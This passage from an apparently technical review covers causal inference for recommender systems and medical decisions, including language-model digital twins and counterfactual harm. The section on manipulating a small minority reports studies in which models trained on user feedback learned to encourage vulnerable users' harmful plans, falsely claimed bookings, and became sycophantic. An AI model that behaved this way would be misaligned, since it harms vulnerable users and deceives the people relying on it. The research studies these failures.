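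Peng and colleagues point out that the interview project reported a much higher correlation because it compared answers across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. A model can score well on the interview project's measure by knowing which statements most people agree with.

Peng and colleagues tried several more advanced language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232. They also trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same records and up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. So part of the problem is probably that the records contain too little information about how someone will answer an unfamiliar question.

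The twins' answers also differed from each other less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. A company that tested a feed on such twins might therefore underestimate how much its users' responses would vary.

### Average effects and particular people

Twins that can't predict individuals' answers may still predict an average effect. Wang and colleagues tested both abilities in 12 psychology experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. They calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers within each experimental condition, so that the effect of the condition could not inflate it. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the average effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation was 0.003, so the twins provided almost no information about who would answer above or below the average. Across the experiments,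 the median correlation was 0.028.

Wang and colleagues explain that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among the people in each condition wouldn't change the average effect. Matching the average therefore can't show that a twin resembles the person it models more than it resembles a stranger.

In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the average effect among the twins had the wrong sign. The twins got the direction of the average effect right in only seven of the 12 experiments. Wang and colleagues then tried predicting how Democrats and Republicans view each other, where knowing someone's party should make prediction easier. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22.

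*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found a similar split in an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant had seen either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three language models predicted each person's answers with an average error of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as ordinary regressions (23 to 24 points). But the models' estimates of the messages' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. These were small models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so current ones might do better.

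A company would normally choose the simulator that best predicts its existing users. Li and Ji tested this strategy by choosing the models' instructions according to how well they predicted individuals who had seen no message. The instructions that predicted these individuals best made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For environmental actions, Claude's error rose from 8 to 44 points. A feed's designers could make the same mistake if they had data only from users of their current feed.

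Asking a twin about both conditions can also give a poor estimate of the average effect. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the full records of people in two experiments on default options, one about organ donation and one about green energy. The model predicted what each person would do under both conditions, but the resulting estimates of the average effects were substantially biased.

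*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a model by Perkowski that helps explain when this method works. In the model, a twin's answer differs from the person's because of an error specific to the person, an error specific to the condition, and random noise. Subtracting the twin's answer under one condition from its answer under the other removes the error specific to the person. The average effect is then correct if the errors for the two conditions are equal, so twins can give the right average even if they are wrong about every person. The simplest version of the model assumes that the treatment affects everyone equally, so it leaves out individual differences in the effect.

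Testing twins on familiar experiments can also make them seem more accurate than they are. Peng and colleagues found that twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known published experiment but not in a new one. The researchers suspect that the language model had learned the published result from its training data. It could not learn the effects of a new feed this way, because there are no published results for that feed.

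### What a twin could add to a trial

All of these tests compare a twin's answer with what the person did under one condition. They don't test the difference between the twin's answers under the two conditions, which is its estimate of the individual effect. They also test only single answers, whereas a preference trajectory can involve months of changes that build on each other.

If a twin used only facts recorded before a trial and perfectly predicted every participant's outcome in both groups, the company could trust the twin's two predictions about Ruth. This would be the deterministic exception to the causal hierarchy theorem. A less accurate twin's predictions can still be used as another measured characteristic to narrow the bounds on individual effects.

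A twin as accurate as those researchers have found so far would not narrow the bounds much. In the running example, the trial alone shows that the agent's feed moved at most 40% of users away from finance. Suppose a twin sorted users into a more interested half and a less interested half, with a correlation of 0.2 between its sorting and users' actual interest under each feed. About 60% of the first half and 40% of the second would be interested in finance with the baseline feed, and about 70% and 50% with the agent's. The agent's feed could then have moved at most 30% of the first half and 40% of the second away from finance, or 35% of all users.

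## The dispute over whether decisions should depend on individual counterfactuals

Researchers have put a lot of work into narrowing the range of possible individual effects, but some statisticians think decision-makers have no use for them. They think a doctor who knows a patient's chances of survival with and without a drug should choose the option with the better chances, regardless of how many similar patients the drug would save and how many it would kill. Others think those numbers matter a great deal, especially to the patient. The two sides argue mainly about medicine, where everyone agrees which outcome is better.

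### Same average, different drugs

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that doctors should consider individual effects. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. This result could mean that the drug has no effect on survival, or that it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. A policymaker might not care which is true, but Mueller and Pearl think a patient would. If the drug also relieved pain, anyone could safely take it in the first case, but in the second, people who could bear the pain would avoid it for fear of dying.

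The trial can't distinguish these drugs, but records of patients who chose whether to take the drug sometimes can. If all of these patients survive, both those who took the drug and those who didn't, the drug must affect somebody, because otherwise 10% of them would have died whatever they chose.

Mueller and Pearl's main example is a drug for a deadly disease. Men and women have almost identical results in a trial, but their results differ in a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug.

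| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive when assigned the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survive when assigned no drug | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug when free to | 70% | 70% |
| Survive among those who choose it | 27% | 70% |
| Survive among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |

Of 100 men, 70 choose the drug and 49 of those survive. According to the trial, 49 would also survive if all 100 took it, so none of the 30 who avoid the drug would survive if they took it. Without it, 21 of those 30 survive. According to the trial, only 21 of the 100 would survive if nobody took the drug, so everyone who chose it would have died without it. The drug therefore saves 49 men in 100 and kills 21, while another 30 die either way. By the same reasoning, it saves 28 women in 100 and kills none.

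Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation but that a man has serious cause for concern. If doctors could identify the men whom the drug would kill and withhold it from them, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%.

This is a good reason to study individual effects. An average benefit of 28 points doesn't show that a test for the right trait could save another 21 men in 100. The argument about pain relief is weaker. Whichever kind of drug it is, a patient who can't find out how it would affect her has a 10% chance of dying whether or not she takes it. The kind of drug should matter to her only if she thinks dying from the drug is worse than dying from the disease, or if she might learn more before deciding.

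### Counting recoveries

Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". Dawid and Senn's rule is to compare the chances of recovery with and without treatment, given what the doctor knows about the patient, and choose the option with the higher chance. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries.

Dawid and Senn use the figures for men to show what can go wrong. Suppose a doctor takes "first, do no harm" to mean that killing one man is as bad as failing to save three. The drug saves 49 men in 100 and kills 21, but the doctor counts those 21 deaths as 63 and withholds it. Only 21% of men then survive, compared with 49% if they had been given the drug. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

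Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make the point more generally in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, which distinguishes two meanings of harm. A treatment does counterfactual harm if that particular patient would have done better without it, and interventionist harm if patients with the same relevant characteristics do worse with it on average. A policymaker who cares only about deaths can choose the option with the fewest. One who gives extra weight to counterfactual harm faces additional constraints, so in general more people will die.

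The arithmetic is right, but it can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether only the number of deaths matters. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, begin with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a runaway trolley kill five people or steer it towards one. Someone who refuses to steer can agree that steering would lead to fewer deaths, but they think killing is worse than letting die.

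However, unlike the driver, the doctor can't tell who would be killed. Withholding the drug from all the men reduces each man's chance of survival, as far as anyone can tell, from 49% to 21%. Most of them would presumably object, so it is unclear whom the doctor is protecting.

Sarvet and Stensrud add that nobody could check whether a policy had reduced counterfactual harm, because patients almost never learn what would have happened otherwise. They also doubt that medical ethics requires doctors to avoid such harm. If trials find two treatments equally good, a doctor may normally prescribe either, even though some patients would have done better with the other. In American malpractice cases, courts consider whether a patient would have been unharmed "but for" the doctor's actions. On one interpretation, the doctor is liable only if this was certain at the time of treatment. The ordinary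 survival rates under the two courses of action would then be 0% and 100%, so a court would need no further information about individuals. Sarvet and Stensrud say they are not promoting either approach.

### Detecting harm with ordinary averages

In a later commentary, Mueller and Pearl argued that doctors need counterfactual analysis to discover harm like the harm in their example. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, show that it can also be detected from ordinary averages. The drug reduces the death rate from 100% to 30% among men who would choose it, but raises the rate from 30% to 100% among men who would avoid it. If a doctor asked each man what he would choose and treated him accordingly, 70% would survive. Mueller and Pearl hoped to get this improvement from a marker.

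Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this always works if researchers can properly combine the trial and the survey. The combined data then show that a treatment does some counterfactual harm exactly when they show that it does harm on average, either among people who would choose it or among people who would avoid it.

This weakens the claim that counterfactual reasoning is necessary, but the two approaches still aren't equivalent. The theorem covers only harm that can be proved from the data, and a cautious doctor may also worry about harm that the data don't rule out. The trial results are consistent with the drug killing anywhere from 0% to 21% of patients. Neither analysis would detect harm, but a doctor who gave killing three times the weight might still withhold the drug.

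Dawid and Senn doubt that researchers can combine the two sources in practice, because people who join trials differ from people who don't. Even trials can differ from each other. In the arthritis study TARGET, some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, but patients taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts.

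The exact answers in Mueller and Pearl's example also depend on unusual numbers. They are possible only because everyone who would choose the drug is certain to die without it, and because the outcome with the drug is also certain for everyone who would avoid it. Dawid and Senn keep the trial results but change the survey so that 29% of those who choose the drug survive, as do 33% of those who avoid it. The drug could then save between 28% and 40% of patients and kill between 0% and 12%.

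### "Do no harm" with an unknown number of victims

Ben-Michael and colleagues accept that a decision-maker may consider it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and ask what follows when nobody knows how many deaths a treatment causes. Let g be the value of saving a patient and l the loss from killing one. If treatment costs nothing, the average gain from treating is

g × (share saved) − l × (share killed)

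The share saved equals the average effect, τ, plus the share killed, e. Substituting this gives

gτ − (l − g)e

If g and l are equal, the last term disappears and the average effect is enough. Otherwise the answer depends on e, which a trial can usually only narrow to a range.

For the drug with survival rates of 49% and 21%, if g is 1 and l is 3, the gain is 0.28 − 2e. Since e is between 0 and 0.21, the gain could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.28, so the doctor can't tell whether treating is better than not treating.

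Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the value of the best decision the doctor could have made had she known e, minus the value of the decision she made.

| Decision | Regret if the drug kills nobody | Regret if it kills 21% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Don't treat | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

This rule recommends treating, and would until l reached about 3.7. But Ben-Michael and colleagues also consider a rule that minimises the worst possible loss compared with never treating anyone. Treating could be 0.14 worse than never treating, so this second rule recommends not treating. Both rules are cautious and use the same data and values, but they lead to opposite decisions. Sarvet and Stensrud object that choosing between such rules is another subjective decision, which someone who relies on averages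 doesn't have to make.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also applied their method to real data on right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure. Which patients the method recommended for the procedure varied substantially with the weight given to harm and the policy used for comparison.

*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows why this difficulty is hard to avoid. When there are only two options, any counterfactual utility whose average value a trial can always determine leads to the same decisions as some ordinary utility. Giving extra weight to harm therefore either makes no difference to the decision or requires information that a trial may not provide. With three or more options, a trial can always determine the average value of some counterfactual utilities that lead to different decisions from any ordinary utility.

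A further problem can arise when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) points out that ranking treatments by how much counterfactual harm they do can lead in a circle. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, who live for the following numbers of years:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
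| Treatment C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Switching from A to B shortens the lives of two out of three types of patient, as does switching from B to C or from C to A. A doctor who wanted to harm as few patients as possible would therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though patients live two years on average with each.

### One alternative history, or only probabilities

So far, we have assumed that each patient has one definite outcome with the drug and another without it. Dawid and Senn think this assumption makes sense only if the present state of the world completely determines the future. Even then, they see no point in imagining what a doctor could do with information she doesn't have.

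Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show how the assumption can lead to absurd advice. A player must fire either a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or one that kills with probability 1/7. Obviously the second gun is better. But suppose the player has a definite outcome with each gun, and the two outcomes are independent. Switching to the safer gun would then save the player with probability 6/42 and kill them with probability 5/42. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, the value of switching is

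0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

so the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is to treat the outcome with each gun as random, so that the player has a probability of survival but no predetermined fate. Switching then raises everyone's probability of survival by 1/42 without harming anybody, and its value is 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the roulette example with two antidotes to a snakebite. One fails in the one-sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as in roulette, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whose genes would have let them survive with the old one. In this case, they think it may be reasonable to give extra weight to harm. Many real cases lie in between. For example, a headache drug might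 never work for migraine sufferers but work some of the time for everyone else.

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) looks for a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. Pearl attributes apparent chance to hidden variables that determine the outcome. Beckers agrees with Dawid that such variables may not correspond to anything real. This can happen even in a deterministic world, if we describe it in broad terms. For example, "being grateful" can affect what someone does, but nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states count as gratitude.

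Unlike Dawid and Senn, Beckers thinks we can still reason about counterfactuals in such cases. If a model includes every real cause of an outcome, Beckers treats the remaining chance as independent between the two histories. With survival rates of 49% with the drug and 21% without it, the drug would save 0.49 × 0.79 = 39% of patients and kill 0.51 × 0.21 = 11%. The fresh-draw simulator of Ruth's feed is built on the same assumption. Beckers notes that Dawid himself once suggested this kind of independence.

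The calculation would be wrong for the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, because what a man would choose predicts whether he survives, and a model that leaves this out is incomplete. Beckers accepts that complete models may be hard to find, and expects them mainly for systems that people have built, such as computer programs. Knowing the probabilities doesn't show that they should guide decisions either, since the roulette calculation also assumed independence and it recommended the worse gun.

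Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend counterfactual utilities against the charge of incoherence. They treat survival as a different outcome depending on whether the alternative would have killed you. They prove that preferences over outcomes defined this way can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that forbids circular rankings. Violations of the axioms can appear when someone translates these preferences back into a ranking of what actually happens.

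They also apply the roulette numbers to bail decisions. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would not be rearrested before trial if the judge released them, and 6/7 would not be if the judge required cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants and causes the rearrest of another 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to harm that the state causes, and so release the defendants.

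Koch and colleagues also show that Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is ambiguous. One can write the same utility in two ways that match when survival is certain or impossible but differ at probabilities in between. Under one version, the safer gun is the better choice, while the other gives −1/21 again.

They answer the charge of incoherence with their proof, but someone with coherent preferences could still choose the more dangerous gun. A doctor also can't use the proof to learn how many patients a drug kills, although Koch and colleagues identify the counterfactual utilities for which she wouldn't need to know that number.

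### Preferences instead of survival

A company choosing a feed is in some ways like a doctor choosing a drug, because it imposes an outcome on people who could have had a different one. But doctors and patients agree that survival is better than death, whereas people don't agree on whether an interest in finance is better than a love of football. Under Dawid and Senn's rule, the company therefore has nothing to maximise until someone decides which preferences are better. It needs the same decision to apply "do no harm" or Kallus's fraction negatively affected, because both depend on which changes are harmful. The company could instead count every change it causes as harmful, but a trial would usually give it only a range for the number of users it had changed. It would also have to decide whether Ruth is more like the snakebite patient or the roulette player. If her settled traits determine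 what she would want with each feed, the agent's feed may have changed her in particular. If her tastes depend mostly on which stories happened to come up early, as in Pólya's urn, there may be no definite set of preferences that she would otherwise have had.

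## When average effects are enough to train an agent

A company that trains a feed needs to know what Ruth would have wanted without the feed only if the training objective depends on that. A randomized trial gives the exact value of some objectives and only a range for others. Even an objective with an exact value may fail to discourage the influence the company is worried about. For each type of objective below, we therefore ask whether averages determine it and whether it discourages that influence. The derivations are our own except where we name a source.

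All the examples use the same trial, in which 50% of users favour finance under the baseline policy and 60% under the agent policy. In population A the agent moved 10% of users towards finance and nobody away. In population B it moved 50% towards finance and 40% away.

### Objectives that use one history at a time

Let r be any score that depends on what happens to a user under one policy. Suppose the company wants to reward only improvements, so it subtracts the score that the same user would have had under the baseline. The average reward is then

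E[r(Y(π)) − r(Y(π₀))] = E[r(Y(π))] − E[r(Y(π₀))]

The right-hand side has one average for each policy, and a trial estimates both. The last term doesn't depend on the agent policy, so subtracting it lowers every feed's score by the same amount. If the score is 1 for each user who favours finance, the agent's feed gets 0.60, and a rival feed that interests 55% of users in finance gets 0.55. Subtracting the baseline of 0.50 leaves 0.10 and 0.05, so the agent's feed still scores higher.

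Averages are therefore enough for this objective, but subtracting the score Bob would have had if the system had left him alone does not discourage influence. Whatever that score is, converting him to conspiracy theories is still the most rewarding plan.

The score can be complicated as long as it depends only on what happens in one history. A company can reward a feed when someone reads part two of an article after part one, or when a user's satisfaction rises steadily for a year, because it can record all of this for the same person.

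*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* proves a more general rule for choosing between treatments. When a loss depends on all of a person's potential outcomes, trial data determine its average if and only if the loss is additive, meaning it is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome. Losses that are not additive include the size of the difference between two outcomes, their product, and a loss that treats causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it.

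### How Google measured what users learned about advertisements

Google has used long-run averages to change a real ranking system. People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which advertisers call ads blindness. Good advertisements can have the opposite effect. An ordinary A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users, can miss both effects if it ends before users have learned anything.

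Suppose a search page shows two advertisements and users click on 10% of them, which gives 20 clicks per 100 pages. With a third advertisement, the click rate falls to 8%, but the total rises to 24. After three months, users have learned to ignore the extra advertisements, so the rate falls to 6% and the total to 18. Someone choosing by total clicks would therefore add the third advertisement after a short test but not after a long one.

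Running the test for longer is not enough to measure the learning, because the immediate effect of a third advertisement also changes with the season and with other updates to the search engine. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it basically impossible to correct for such changes with a statistical model, so after months of different treatment they gave both groups the same version of the page. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had experienced before.

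This method gives no results until the treatment ends. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers added another group, drawn afresh each day from a large pool of users who normally saw the old version. In the example, some people have seen three advertisements for three months, and others see three today for the first time. Both groups see the same page, but the first group clicks on 6% of the advertisements and the second on 8%. The two-point difference is the average effect of the earlier exposure. The experiment is designed to measure this carryover, which spoils many tests on a single person.

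In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. After each change, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The paper reports that the main driver was the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on, including the quality of the pages they led to. That allowed Google to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements.

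In 2011 Google changed its ad-ranking function to account for the long-term impact of showing each ad. It also halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

They measured all this learning across the population, "not on a per-user basis". That was enough because Google wanted to count the change in users' habits as a result of its policy. Everything in the objective came from one history, in which people saw certain advertisements, learned from them and clicked more or less often afterwards. If Google had wanted to count only the clicks that people would have made with their old habits, it would have needed to combine two histories.

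The experiments are limited evidence about preferences. They measured clicks, and people may ignore advertisements without any change in what they want. Google also randomized cookies, which identify browsers rather than people, and browsers that keep their cookies for months could be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would be unlikely to vary with the quality of the advertisements as closely as their results did.

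### Penalties on a shift in the average or the distribution

A company that wants to limit influence might subtract a penalty for moving the average preference in either direction:

average reward − λ |E[Y(π)] − E[Y(π₀)]|

Here λ scales the penalty. The baseline now affects which feed is best, and a trial still gives the company everything it needs. But preference changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the penalty is 0.1λ in both populations.

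A feed can reduce this penalty by influencing more people. If it has moved 10% of users towards finance, it can bring the average back to 50% by moving another 10% away. The penalty is then zero, although the feed has changed twice as many people. If the users who gave up finance now click more on football, the feed has also increased its reward.

Comparing whole distributions catches some of what the average misses. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change that could turn one distribution into another:

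W = min E|Y − Y′|

where the minimum is over every way of pairing the outcomes in the baseline distribution with those in the agent distribution. One of these pairings is the true one, which matches each person's two outcomes. The true average change therefore can't be smaller than W.

In the running example, the pairing that requires the least change leaves 90% of users unchanged and moves 10% towards finance, so W is 0.1. That is the correct average size of individual changes in population A, but the correct value in population B is 0.9. For a yes-or-no preference, W always equals the size of the shift in the average, so it adds no information beyond that shift.

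It is more useful for preferences on a scale. Suppose every user would be at 0.5 with the baseline feed, and the agent's feed moves half of them to 0.3 and half to 0.7. The average stays at 0.5, but W is 0.2, the distance each person moved. But in the earlier example, where users at 0.3 and 0.7 swap places, W is zero.

Apart from sampling error, a penalty based on W never overstates how much change a feed caused, but it can greatly understate it. If a company used W for the cap on influence that Kanwal and Tran propose, a value above the cap would prove that the feed had too much influence, but the feed could still have too much influence when W was below the cap.

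### Objectives that multiply two histories

In their recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues multiply the item a user chose with the agent's feed by the preferences the user would have had with a random one. For any two quantities X and V that belong to the same person,

E[XV] = E[X] E[V] + Cov(X, V)

The covariance measures whether people with a high X also tend to have a high V. When X comes from one policy and V from another, a trial that gives each person only one policy cannot measure this covariance.

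Let X be 1 if a user favours finance under the agent policy and V be 1 if the same user would favour it under the baseline. The product of the averages is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The average product is the share of users who would favour finance either way, which is 0.5 in population A and 0.1 in population B. The covariance could be anything from −0.2 to +0.2.

| Quantity | Population A | Population B | Does the trial determine it? |
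|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Average size of the individual change | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| Average product of the two outcomes | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |

Leaving the covariance out of Carroll and colleagues' objective would mean scoring everyone's choices by the average user's preferences. The term that scores choices would then give the feed no more credit for showing gardening stories to people who would have loved gardening anyway than for showing them to people who would have hated it. A simulator can supply a covariance, but the programmer's assumptions determine its value. The covariance is certain to be zero only if one of the two quantities is the same for everybody, for example if a random feed would leave all users with identical preferences.

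An inexact estimate can still be useful, since training mainly requires ranking one policy above another. Estimates from Carroll and colleagues' learned user model were too high for the recommenders without a penalty, but still lower than those for the penalised ones. If the gap between the two had been smaller, the same error could have reversed the order.

Measured characteristics reduce the uncertainty by moving part of the covariance into the data. If the company divides its users into groups,

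E[XV] = E[X] E[V] + covariance between the group averages + average covariance within groups

A trial reveals the first two terms. Suppose again that half the users are past finance readers, of whom 80% would favour finance under the baseline and 90% under the agent policy, compared with 20% and 30% of the others. The product of the overall averages is 0.30, and the covariance of the group averages adds 0.09, so the first two terms sum to 0.39. The covariance within groups must lie between −0.04 and +0.11, so the average product is between 0.35 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 to 0.50 without the groups. Recording more characteristics narrows the range only if they predict how people respond.

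Splitting users into groups also improves a penalty on the average shift. If past finance readers fell from 80% to 70% while the others rose from 20% to 50%, the overall shift would be 0.1, but the average size of the two groups' shifts would be 0.2. The feed could still avoid the penalty by moving people in opposite directions within a group, which is a real possibility if it can tell users apart in ways the company hasn't recorded.

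### A baseline that can be wrong about Ruth

To remove the incentive to change Ruth's preferences, a company doesn't need an accurate estimate of what they would have been. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues scores an action a as

U(a, z̄)

where z̄ is whatever the company has put in place of her later preferences. Suppose two actions differ only in how they would change what Ruth wants. Both get the same score, because z̄ is the same for both. This remains true if z̄ is the average of other people's preferences, or simply a bad guess.

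A randomized trial can supply a usable baseline. The company can use the average preferences of users with the random feed as the baseline for Ruth. Nothing the agent does to Ruth can affect that average, as long as users don't influence each other.

An inaccurate baseline can still lead to bad choices. In the earlier example, Ruth clicks on 20% of finance stories and 40% of local ones, and a month of heavy finance coverage would raise her rate for finance to 60%. If the company's baseline for finance is 30% instead of the correct 20%, local news still scores higher, and the feed shows her local stories instead of shifting her toward finance. If the baseline is 50%, the feed shows her finance stories because it calculates that she will click on half of them. The calculation gives no credit for making her keener on finance, but a month of finance stories makes her keener anyway.

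The baseline also gives the wrong estimate of the effect on Ruth. Suppose the company assumes that every user had a 50% chance of favouring finance under the baseline. Its estimate of the average effect, 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, is correct. But each user's true baseline outcome is either 0 or 1, so the company's estimate of each individual effect is off by 0.5. Ruth favours finance, so her estimated effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the true effect is either 0 or 1.

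The incentive disappears only if the agent can't influence the baseline. If the company recalculated the baseline each month from users of the agent's own feed, the agent could gain later rewards by shifting preferences now. The separation is incomplete in a method by Krueger and colleagues, which keeps moving each recommender to a different set of users so that it isn't rewarded for its own influence. Every few steps, the recommender returns to the same users, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method only weakens the incentive. In their simulation, it slowed the drift in preferences at first but eventually led to more drift, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

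Carroll and colleagues' penalty is more sensitive to errors. It only offsets the incentive to change preferences, so it may be too small if the company's estimate of the baseline is wrong.

### Manipulating a small minority

An average can look acceptable while a system treats a few people very badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a team led by Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist. Some users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs, and gave good feedback when they got it. Others gave good feedback for sound advice.

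Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It identified them by how they described themselves, which suggested, for instance, that they depended heavily on the therapist. The result held when the descriptions did not reveal that these users were gullible.

The training objective here was average approval, which a developer can measure within a single history. Knowing what each user would have wanted under another policy would not have changed that objective. The model failed its users because the objective rewarded approval equally whether the model got it by helping them or by encouraging self-destructive behaviour.

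Averages would also be a poor way to detect the problem. Suppose 2% of conversations were with vulnerable users. If harmful advice rose from 0% to 100% of those conversations and stayed at zero in all others, the overall rate would rise by two percentage points. A company that tolerated increases of up to five points would approve the model. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

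Two remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In a setting where the chatbot's booking tool failed, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming to have booked a ticket, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

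The therapy users already wanted to do something harmful, so the model in that experiment exploited a desire rather than creating one. In a setting closer to preference change, simulated users were undecided about a harmful action, such as trying cigarettes. The model learned to make them more likely to do it because they enjoyed the experience and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup was unrealistic, and they did not test any of their models on real users.

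Their model could single people out because it could detect who was vulnerable. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model can't detect this. They trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were at fault in a dispute, and compared its replies with the verdict of other Reddit users.

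With no validation-seekers in training, the model told about a third of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, about the same share as before training. That share rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers added. The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it had become more likely to side with both groups. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The share rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked for honesty and by 13 among those who didn't.

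When Zhang and colleagues showed the model what each user wanted during training, it mostly targeted particular users instead. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other at-fault posters. A company could not tell which of these patterns had occurred from a rise in the overall rate of agreement alone. The main experiments used one small model and simulated users, but five of six usable public models with similar training also sided with at-fault people who had asked for honesty more often than their original versions did.

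*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In its two experiments, with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people trust and rely on the AI more. Developers who reward models based on users' immediate reactions could therefore reinforce sycophancy.

But people's preference for agreement is slight on average and varies widely. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human judgments that developers use for training. The answer people preferred was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, however, the gap was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in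 another.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, putting a matching profile of a fictional user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This shows that the same model can treat people differently because of the information it is given about them. It does not show targeted manipulation, because the models were not trained to exploit the profiles.

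OpenAI has already been misled by good average results. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. Before release, it compared versions on aggregate measures such as ratings and patterns of use. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, positive results in these A/B tests persuaded the company to launch the update, although some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained of flattery. It thinks the new reward may have contributed to the flattery, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial separately.

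### The worst-affected share of users

Besides the average effect, a company could consider the effect on the people whom a change affects worst. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) studies the average individual effect among the worst-affected 10% of people, or any other share α. Statisticians call this the conditional value at risk. It requires an outcome where higher is better, so for a feed the company might use life satisfaction on a 100-point scale.

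Suppose a new chatbot raises the satisfaction of 98% of users by 2 points and lowers that of the other 2% by 50. The average effect is

0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 50 = +0.96

but the average among the worst-affected 2% is −50. No trial reveals this number directly, because nobody can see which users lost 50 points. Kallus shows how to put limits on it.

The upper limit comes from conditional averages. The company estimates the average effect in each group of similar users, ranks the groups, and takes the average effect among the lowest-ranked 2% of users. The average among the truly worst-affected 2% cannot be higher than this, because no other 2% of users has a lower average. If the company had recorded a trait that identifies the vulnerable users, the limit would be −50 and the company would see the harm. If none of the recorded traits were related to vulnerability, the limit would be +0.96, the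 same as the average in every group.

The lower limit depends on how much individual effects can vary within a group. When all groups have the same average effect, one of the bounds that Kallus derives reduces to

average effect − σ √[(1 − α)/α]

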